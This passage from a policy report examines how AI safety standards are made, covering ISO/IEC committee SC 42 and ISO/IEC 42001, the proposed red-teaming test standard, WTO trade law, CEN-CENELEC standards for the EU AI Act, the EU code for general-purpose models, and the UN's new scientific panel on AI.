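War has since undone part of this progress. Recorded casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the mine treaty, had the most. Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a supply of anti-personnel mines in 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty.

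Then members began to leave. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect in March 2025. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five countries border Russia and said they needed mines to deter an attack. In December 2025 the General Assembly still backed the mine treaty by 159 votes to one, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations, but this support did not protect the five countries from Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

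The two bans did the most good where many countries held a weapon that few of them needed, because each new member removed some of those weapons from the world. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work partly the same way. Many countries can build or buy cheap drones, and members could at least stop making and exporting the worst designs. But a member facing an enemy with autonomous drones would come under the same pressure as Finland, and probably sooner.

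Frontier AI development is much more concentrated than the production of mines or drones. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty on training dangerous models, it would cover almost none of the frontier developers. A closer precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated in 2017 without the nuclear powers. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. Members of an AI treaty would at least have leverage from access to their markets, which members of the nuclear ban lack.

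## AI standards at ISO and IEC

No single country can block a text at ISO or IEC, as Russia could in the talks on autonomous weapons. Companies that build AI can also send engineers to help write the standards. The two organisations have published more than 40 documents on AI since 2018. A company that follows the standards most relevant to frontier AI looks for risks, responds to them and keeps records, but it still decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

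### The committee and its output

SC 42, the JTC 1 committee for AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, about a third of them developing countries, and more than 800 experts worked on its projects. Many members take only a limited part in this work. According to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), from the Singaporean government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, just over 35 national bodies were expected at the April 2026 plenary, about half the membership.

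Wael William Diab, an American, chairs the committee until the end of 2027. Experts write the drafts in five working groups, which cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. In 2025 Ireland led two of the groups, and the United States, Japan and China led one each. SC 42 also has six joint groups with other committees, on subjects such as health, finance and software testing.

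By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. A reseller's catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, listed 45 in April 2026. Not all of them contain requirements. Technical reports only give information. One from 2025, for example, describes the benefits AI systems can bring. Technical specifications can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use them where experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard.

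Even agreeing on vocabulary takes years. In April 2024, members allowed 36 months for an amendment adding generative AI to their standard list of terms and set publication for October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). ISO/IEC circulated the draft amendment the following year (ISO/IEC, 2025). Even on schedule, the definition would appear almost four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

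### ISO/IEC 42001, from proposal to certificate

Companies can be certified as following ISO/IEC 42001, which probably gives the standard more practical effect than anything else SC 42 has published. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) recorded the early steps, and the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) gives the voting dates.

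| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2019 | SC 42 sets up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI |
| April 2020 | Members approve a study justifying the standard, which ISO requires for all management system standards |
| October 2020 | Members approve the project plan |
| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | National bodies vote on the final draft |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

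This took just over four years, and ChatGPT appeared about a year before the end. SC 42 didn't have to start again, because the standard is about how a company organises itself and depends very little on what its AI can do. But the standard has no controls specific to generative AI, a gap SC 42 pointed out when it proposed further guidance in 2024.

A company that wants to comply first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It then adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and chooses how to treat those risks. It also has to assess how the systems could affect people and society, set objectives and keep improving. The standard includes a list of controls, and the company must state in writing which it has left out and why.

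Suppose a developer finds that its new model can write malware. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer needs a procedure that would catch this risk, someone responsible for the risk and a documented response. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could withhold the model, filter its answers or accept the risk. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its procedure. If it did, the auditor has no grounds in the standard for telling it not to release the model.

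This still has some value, because a developer with no procedure would have to create one, and regulators, courts and employees can hold the company to a written risk assessment. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added a standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, which requires them to have specialist knowledge of AI.

Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, six months before the standard for auditors was published. Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for some of their AI services. All three sell to large businesses, which often ask suppliers for such certificates. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception, since few companies use international AI standards.

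### A test method without a pass mark

Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is closer to the daily work of a frontier developer. It would standardise how to test systems that answer text prompts with text. It covers benchmarking, which scores every system's answers to the same questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers.

Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The page from the German institute (DIN), *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date. SC 42 discussed the project in Singapore in April 2026. ISO has since listed it as a newly registered project for which a working group has prepared a draft. ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months, so publication could come between March 2027 and September 2028.

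This standard is needed because developers, governments and academics all red-team models in different ways, which makes it hard to compare one company's results with another's. According to the proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* for comment in Britain, model developers are among those asking for a common approach. The standard therefore has a little of the appeal of a coordination standard, since a developer would save the cost of producing several test reports if every customer and regulator accepted the same one.

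However, the drafters intend to describe what a good assessment covers without giving "specific quantitative technical details" such as a minimum number of prompts. One company could therefore follow the standard with 50 prompts and another with 50,000. The proposal also sets no minimum score for releasing a model. It leaves out attacks that poison a model's training data, and a standard for text answers may not cover an agent that operates other software.

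A government could set the missing risk threshold by law, requiring developers to test a model by the standard's red-teaming method and withhold it if its risk exceeded that threshold. Because of the standard, legislators would not have to describe red teaming themselves, but the obligation would come from the law, and how widely it applied would depend on which country passed it.

### The search for a limit

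Qing An, of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, leads the SC 42 project that deals most directly with severe misuse, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). National bodies voted on this form from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The first risk it lists is that AI could help people without specialist training to cause harm, for example with malware or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list also includes convincing errors, leaked personal information and manipulation of people who rely on AI too much.

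The project's most useful idea concerns who should deal with each risk of generative AI. Existing ISO standards do not settle this, and according to the form, it is inefficient to give the job to someone who cannot control the risk. For example, a hospital that buys access to a model can't remove information about pathogens from it, but the developer might be able to. A standard that assigned such risks to developers would be an advance. But the document will be guidance, so it can recommend controls and cannot require them. The latest target date on the form is January 2027.

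China's market regulator describes this as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. That is right if "governing" excludes measuring quality. When voting on the risk guidance began, SC 42 had already agreed to launch a ballot on the quality of generative AI's output, and that ballot opened less than two weeks later, on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*.

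No SC 42 document appears to set a capability level that a general-purpose model must not exceed, or a test result that should halt its training or release. The committee's 2025 plan describes eight recent publications and the subjects of its new projects, which include incident reporting, resilience and testing. None of the descriptions mentions either kind of limit.

Another part of the programme is more likely to produce required safeguards. SC 42 and an IEC committee are writing requirements for AI in safety functions, the parts of a machine that prevent accidents. Their earlier report covers using conventional safety equipment, such as an emergency stop on a robot, to guard machinery controlled by AI. SC 42 also began work in 2021 on controllability, which concerns whether a person can take over from an automated system. A developer could make a system easy to switch off without having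 a rule about when to do so.

This absence comes from the lack of an agreed measure, not from the ISO and IEC voting rules. IEC standards for household appliances have long limited how hot a handle may get, because engineers agree on how to measure the temperature and on how hot is enough to burn a hand. Nobody has an equally settled measure of how much an AI model helps someone build a weapon. One SC 42 working group has put a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) on its roadmap, but scheduled it at least five years ahead.

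### China's projects and American objections

On 24 November 2026, Chinese officials announced that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. 王 and 曹 (2026) reported for state television in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* that China had also registered nearly 400 experts across the AI work of ISO and IEC.

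Only 155 of those registrations are in SC 42 itself, although they cover every working group. The Chinese term refers to registrations, not people, so one engineer in three groups may be counted three times. Even if all 155 were different people, they would make up about a fifth of the committee's experts.

Leading a project also doesn't mean controlling it. China supplies the person who runs the drafting, but the other members still have to approve the text. The NSA's designers edited their own ciphers and still failed to get them approved. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 27 posts to which members reappointed editors in October 2024. China and the United States had two each, while Germany, Britain and Japan had four each. The list leaves out new appointments, and China has probably gained posts since then, but it doesn't suggest that China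 controls the committee.

An official from China's electronics standards institute said that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as a technical reference for judging compliance (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). If so, European companies may soon use a procedure drafted under Chinese leadership to check their training data for errors, which is very different from restricting a frontier model.

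The United States holds the committee's most prominent positions, the chair and the secretariat, but both are supposed to be neutral. American opinions are easier to see in the votes. At the October 2024 plenary, held near Versailles, members considered six requests to launch ballots on new projects. The United States objected to four:

| Proposed subject | Objected | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
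| How to describe a machine-learning model | Britain, United States | 7 |
| Removing personal identities from training data | United States | 1 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | Australia, Britain, United States | 3 |
| Quality of generative AI output | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States | 4 |

All four requests passed. At least two of the subjects, model description and the quality of generative AI output, later became projects. The proposed editors came from China for one request and from India for the other three, so the objections were not aimed only at China. China objected to nothing at that meeting. The resolutions don't record the reasons for the objections. A country might object to starting a project because it dislikes the idea, finds the draft poor, or thinks the programme is already overloaded.

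China and the United States also organise their participation differently. China's market regulator brings leading companies and research institutes together and coordinates 15 technical bodies. In the United States, the government is only one participant in ANSI's work. NIST has tried to speed up standards development with "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with a broad range of contributors and then offers to standards committees.

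American policy has become more openly competitive. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed officials to use international standards bodies to promote innovation and counter Chinese influence. That gives the US government a reason to keep taking part, since by leaving it would lose the chair and much of its say over drafts. It also makes the United States less likely to support a demanding safety standard, particularly one with a Chinese leader.

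### Fifty interviews with people who make and use standards

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about AI standards, including some who write them, some who use them in government or industry, and some who work for rival organisations. They chose this mix partly because standards-makers have an interest in recommending more standards. Interviews were the only practical method because little public information exists on who drafts a standard or which companies adopt it.

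Several interviewees said a multinational can influence more than one vote by placing experts in the national committees of several countries where it operates. The Swedish meeting on OOXML showed how easily companies could take over one committee in a few days. Spreading experts across several countries is legal and takes longer, but it is much harder to detect from the final ballot.

Having time to participate matters as much as having a vote. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while campaigners struggle to find five. Another estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process, so they could spend all of a short project learning how to contribute.

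The interviewees said that members from poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain. The Versailles resolutions only partly support this. Brazil abstained on all six requests for new ballots, but the other 16 abstentions at the plenary came from rich countries such as Germany and Luxembourg. The resolutions can't show the effect of countries that didn't attend. Abstentions don't count in ballots, so the countries with enough experts to form an opinion make the decision.

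The companies with the most at stake do not necessarily take part in developing standards. Interviewees said some established technology companies were very active, but several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. The absent companies had no tradition of standards work and little commercial reason to start. They preferred industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which produce guidance faster.

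The absence of frontier AI developers hurts the standards because the committee has fewer people who have trained or tested a frontier model, and because the absent companies have no stake in the result. Their absence does keep them from weakening a draft. For a standard on testing, though, the loss of expertise probably outweighs that benefit, because developers hold much of the relevant knowledge.

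### Leaving the frontier to faster institutions

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should not try to standardise the newest, "leading-edge" technical questions, which are still changing, unlike "trailing-edge" ones, which experts already understand well. They propose that standards bodies write durable rules about procedure and management, while government AI safety institutes and industry groups supply the technical details and revise them as models change.

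For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test for dangerous biological knowledge before release, use independent testers and keep the results. A safety institute would specify the questions and update them every few months, so the standard would not become obsolete each time a model mastered the test. SC 42 already has formal ties to MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and to the Partnership on AI. Roberts and Ziosi found SC 42's links with safety institutes weak.

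Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the older bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to the IETF's. They rejected the comparison because the internet needed coordination standards, while AI safety mostly needs externality standards. Unlike the newer groups, ISO also has an established certification system and a long record of governments referring to its standards. But they doubted that ISO could simply speed up. Its fast procedures are still slow for AI and involve less scrutiny, and attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the work further because newcomers reopen questions that others thought were settled.

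The case study was fairness in language models, which makes disagreement between countries look especially hard to overcome. One interviewee said that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether a chatbot should help someone make nerve gas. But a detailed public standard for testing this could reveal which dangerous questions testers ask and what a successful answer looks like, which is another reason to leave the details to institutions that can keep them confidential.

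Supporters of ISO and IEC expect more from them. Singapore's agencies argue that a common test method will make results reproducible and comparable, which would help even with frontier models. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 says its broad membership and its ties with more than 85 other committees and organisations help it turn social concerns into technical requirements. The committee has grown steadily, and certification began less than two years after the standard came out. It is also one of the few places where American and Chinese experts can work on the same text about AI-assisted weapons.

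In a joint statement at a summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU promised to pay more attention to human rights and the social effects of technology, to include more kinds of participants and to help countries build expertise. These commitments address some of the complaints that Roberts and Ziosi heard. They don't address the slow pace of the process or the absence of frontier developers, and wider participation could make the process slower.

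The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose seems sensible, and Singapore's draft already follows it by leaving the numbers to others. But this division works only if someone with authority connects the parts. Otherwise a developer could follow the ISO procedure, choose the easiest test and truthfully say that it met the standard.

### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can give a voluntary standard some legal force. The agreement took effect in 1995 and is meant to stop governments from using product rules as disguised protection for their own industries. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard as a basis for its rules, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security.

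A dispute over tinned fish shows how this works. The European Union allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius, the UN's food standards body, also allowed other species with a suitable label, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported one of those species, complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2002. The EU then changed its rule. Although the Codex standard was voluntary, the EU could not ignore it without a good reason.

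The same argument could apply to AI products. If a country required its own safety tests when an ISO/IEC method existed, an exporting country could ask why the international method was not sufficient. Regulators who follow an international standard for a safety purpose also get some protection, because trade judges presume that their rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. That could matter to a small country without the resources to defend its own test against a complaint from the United States or China.

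But the agreement constrains only governments that choose to regulate. It does not oblige the United States or China to adopt any AI safety rule, and it places no duties on developers. Roberts and Ziosi note that the exceptions let national rules diverge from international standards in practice, and a government could easily argue that a test method with no minimum number of prompts is an ineffective way to prevent a catastrophe.

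The agreement may also not cover frontier AI. It applies to goods, but customers mostly use the strongest models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The agreement on services does not oblige governments as strongly to base their rules on international standards. Enforcement has also weakened, because the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can therefore often stall it by appealing.

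Where trade law does apply, it could even work against safety. Exporters can use it to argue against national rules that are stricter than the international standard, but no one can use it to object that a country has no rules at all. If ISO and IEC adopted a lenient standard for testing frontier models, a country that wanted a tougher one would have to be ready to defend it.

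## European standards for the AI Act, made under weighted votes

In the European Union, a government authority does connect technical standards to the law. The AI Act sets general requirements, and two standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC), write the technical detail. Their members come from 34 countries, most of which also vote at ISO and IEC, but larger countries' votes count for more at CEN and CENELEC. The AI standards were still very late, so equal voting is probably not why standards are slow in general.

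### How CEN and CENELEC count votes

Experts draft by consensus, much as they do at ISO. National bodies then vote during a 12-week public enquiry, and usually again in an eight-week formal vote on the final text.

Under the current rules (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a standard at CEN needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Neither body counts abstentions. Germany's vote therefore weighs about ten times as much as Iceland's at CENELEC, and about 200 times as much in CEN's population test.

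When the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested a standard, officials count the votes twice. One count includes all 34 members, and the other includes only the 29 in the European Economic Area, which excludes Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. A 2022 EU regulation required this so that countries outside the area could not decide the content of standards that support EU law.

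Suppose that all 34 members vote at CEN on a requested standard, and only Germany, France and Austria vote no:

| | Countries in favour (at least 55%) | Population in favour (at least 65%) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 34 members | 31 (91%) | 74.3% | passes |
| The 29 EEA members | 26 (90%) | 64.7% | fails |

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the technical committee then looks for a compromise. If the bodies' governing Technical Board cannot agree on one either, the EEA members decide by another weighted vote, in which Germany, France and Austria could block the standard again. If each country had had one vote and the ISO/IEC thresholds had applied, the three would have lost easily. They would also have lost at CENELEC, whose weights favour large countries less.

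Small countries keep some protection. The 14 smallest EEA members have only 9% of the area's population, but if they all vote no, support falls to 15 countries out of 29, or 52%, and the standard fails.

Once a standard passes both counts, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, even if the member voted no. ISO does not require this of its members. The United States and China have no vote, although American companies can take part through their European offices.

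### What the Commission asked for

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and software that helps run a power grid. The requested subjects included risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and the provider's quality management system.

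These standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal effect. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and any system that conforms to it is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

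For example, if a company selling recruitment software followed a cited standard on data quality, a regulator who thought its data inadequate would have to rebut the presumption that it complied with the Act. A competitor could comply in another way, but without that presumption it would have to show that its method met the Act's requirements. Firms usually have no commercial reason to follow an externality standard, but the presumption gives them one.

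### Three years to the first standard

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. The other main dates come from CEN-CENELEC, from *AI Agents Under EU Law* by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), and from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
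| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request, with a deadline of August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The public enquiry on the quality management standard, prEN 18286, ends |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt it as EN 18286 |
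| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect after the Commission cites it |

Euronews (2025) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run past its August 2025 deadline and into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders".

They first cleared other work out of the way. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board stopped registering proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation. Two weeks later the boards of both organisations went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes:

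- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
- If a draft won the vote held during its public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

The second change departed further from the ordinary rules, which let a committee skip the formal vote only if it has accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. Now a technical flaw could remain in the first edition even if a critic had correctly identified it, and companies would rely on that edition when the law took effect.

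Several key people involved in the work opposed the measures, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. That is a reasonable defence of the first change, since a small group can draft faster than a large one without having the last word. It is less convincing as a defence of the second, because people can take part in an enquiry without being able to affect the text in time.

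The European Union then delayed parts of the law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons why compliance had become harder than expected. It moved the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. The EU could have kept the original dates, because the Act's requirements do not legally depend on standards, but companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

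EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard with legal effect in late October 2026. The others, including those on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias, were in development. Even if CEN and CENELEC publish some in December, most will probably not have legal effect by the end-of-year target, because the Commission must first cite them, and it took three months after publication to cite EN 18286.

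### How much of the delay came from voting

National ballots took up little of the time spent on the standards. EN 18286 went through both the public enquiry and the formal vote, which together last 20 weeks under the rules, or about 12% of the 38 months between the Commission's request and adoption. Nannini and colleagues found that six of the seven main drafts had not entered public enquiry by early 2026, so no country had yet had a chance to vote against them.

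Several things may explain why the drafts were stuck at an earlier stage. JTC 21 started on the Commission's request more than a year before the AI Act was final. It also had to turn legal ideas such as fundamental rights into instructions engineers could follow. And it was very large. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a plenary in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. The decision to hand six drafts to a small group suggests that CEN and CENELEC saw the drafting as what was holding the standards up.

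AI may not be an unusually slow subject for standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four. EN 18286 took just over three years, while ISO/IEC 42001, which national bodies approved under equal votes, took just over four. JTC 21 could build on the ISO/IEC text, so EN 18286's shorter time isn't good evidence for weighted voting.

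So the European case mostly rules out equal voting as a cause of delay, but it doesn't rule out consensus drafting, which CEN and CENELEC share with ISO and IEC. Weighted votes might still slow the drafting indirectly if experts spend months satisfying Germany or France before a ballot. Experts at ISO have a similar reason to satisfy any group of countries large enough to block a draft.

### Why Europe did not simply use ISO/IEC 42001

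ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, was already available. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office said in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text of the AI Act. It could hardly have matched, because national bodies finished voting on the ISO/IEC text on 1 December 2023, a week before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act.

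The deeper mismatch is probably over who decides what counts as good enough. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that to the company, while the European draft, as Smith explains, defines quality as compliance with the Act's obligations. A company could meet the ISO/IEC standard by carefully managing risks to its own business, but the Act is meant to protect other people, such as a job applicant whom the software rejects.

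The European standards draw on the international work. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that maps its structure to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can reuse much of what it already has. JTC 21's supporting drafts on system logging and on evaluating language software are joint texts with ISO and IEC.

### A code for general-purpose models

The standards above concern what people use AI for, and a frontier model's power alone does not make it high-risk. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which places the strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or designated by the Commission. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead.

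The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Ziosi, Roberts's co-author on the interview study of AI standards. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment. Work began in September 2024, and the experts finished on 10 July 2025 after three public drafts. They missed the Act's deadline by ten weeks, but the process took less than ten months and involved no national ballot.

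The code is also far more specific about severe risks. Its safety chapter names four that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must define measurable risk levels in advance, test their models against them, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. They usually must also bring in outside evaluators. They send the AI Office a report on each model and must notify it of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

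ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer to accept the risk of its model writing malware. Under the code, the developer would have to justify that decision to a regulator, using criteria it had set beforehand. But each signatory writes its own criteria, so two signatories could accept different levels of risk.

Other parts of the code are closer to a management standard. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, to provide the staff, money and computing power these roles need, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still discussed how developers should interpret this commitment. Its conclusions include a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, which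 it identified as the area most in need of clarification.

Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the code within about a month, as did Mistral of France. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. By comparison, EN 18286 has the formal approval of Europe's national bodies, but it won't be clear how much companies use it until the high-risk rules are closer to taking effect.

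The companies also had legal reasons to sign. Since August 2025 the Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models sold in the EU, whether or not the developer signed, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Signing is a relatively simple way to show compliance, although, as the European Parliament points out, only a harmonised standard can bring a presumption of conformity. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

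The code shows that detailed rules on severe risks can be ready within a year when a law requires them and few developers have to follow them. Its speed doesn't prove that experts who don't vote will always do better. The code's safety chapter had to suit perhaps a dozen companies that already tested their models for similar dangers, while JTC 21 was writing for thousands of firms, from makers of medical devices to suppliers of police software.

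### Who gave the experts the right to decide?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that AI developers had workshops with the code's drafters that other participants could not attend. In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely optional. Meta, by contrast, complained that unelected drafters were adding duties that legislators had never approved.

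Defenders reply that elected legislators wrote the code's role into the Act, and that the Commission and a board of member-state representatives assessed the finished text and found it adequate. A developer who dislikes the code can also comply with the Act in another way. These points answer Meta's objection fairly well, but not the complaint about access, because official approval of the final text doesn't show what was removed from it in private meetings. The drafters did need the developers' knowledge, but the AI Office could have published full records of those workshops.

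National ballots would not necessarily have solved this problem. JTC 21 has them, and a complaint about the transparency of its work and its mix of experts still went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the Commission should do more to open up the process. A ballot would have let national bodies formally reject the code, which critics of its human rights provisions might have welcomed. But the United States, where most of the code's leading signatories are based, and China, whose developers had not signed, would have had no vote.

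## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The United States and China both have a vote in the UN General Assembly, unlike in Europe. In August 2025, the Assembly created two AI bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence and the Dialogue is for discussing policy, but neither can make rules.

### What the two bodies may do

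The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to analysing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel publishes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs if it thinks they are needed. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could report that certain models help people make biological weapons, but it could not tell developers to withhold those models. It has no right to demand test results from a company. The resolution also restricts both the panel and the global dialogue to non-military AI.

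The UN Secretary-General chose 40 candidates after an open call, taking governments' nominations into account, and the General Assembly appointed them. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The selection must balance regions and genders, and no more than two members may share a nationality or employer. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. That 10% limit is higher than their countries' 1% share of Assembly votes, but it leaves little room for people who have trained a frontier model.

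The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion.

The Dialogue will come closest to negotiation in 2027, when its co-chairs must consult governments to try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 agreement on technology. The resolution sets no voting procedure for the consultations and gives the result no legal force. The Assembly can use the same review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

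### The vote on the panel's members

The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have asked for a vote, as it did the same day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, when it cast the only vote against.

The United States had decided to object openly by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. It requested a recorded vote and lost by 117 to two, according to the UN. Paraguay also voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 members cast no vote, so the supporters made up 61% of the membership, which was still far more than they needed.

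The American representative cited sovereignty and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In her view, it should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, regretting the vote and asking that developing countries be fairly included in governing AI. Spain, which had led the negotiations on the resolution with Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on each other and that no state can build the necessary arrangements alone. The European Union also welcomed the panel, in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined.

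The American objection is weak as a description of the panel, because a body that isn't allowed to prescribe policy can't regulate anyone. It is more reasonable as a worry that the 2027 consultations could lead governments to give the UN a larger role, similar to the fear the United States had about the ITU in Dubai. But that worry applies much more to the Dialogue than to a panel of scientists.

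Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, alleging that he had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Britain voted for the panel and asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The request seems sensible, since governments that distrust one member will want to know how much influence that member has over the panel's reports.

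### Two days in Geneva

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in early July 2026, just before the ITU's AI for Good summit. The panel's members, who had been in office for less than five months, presented what the ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) called preliminary findings.

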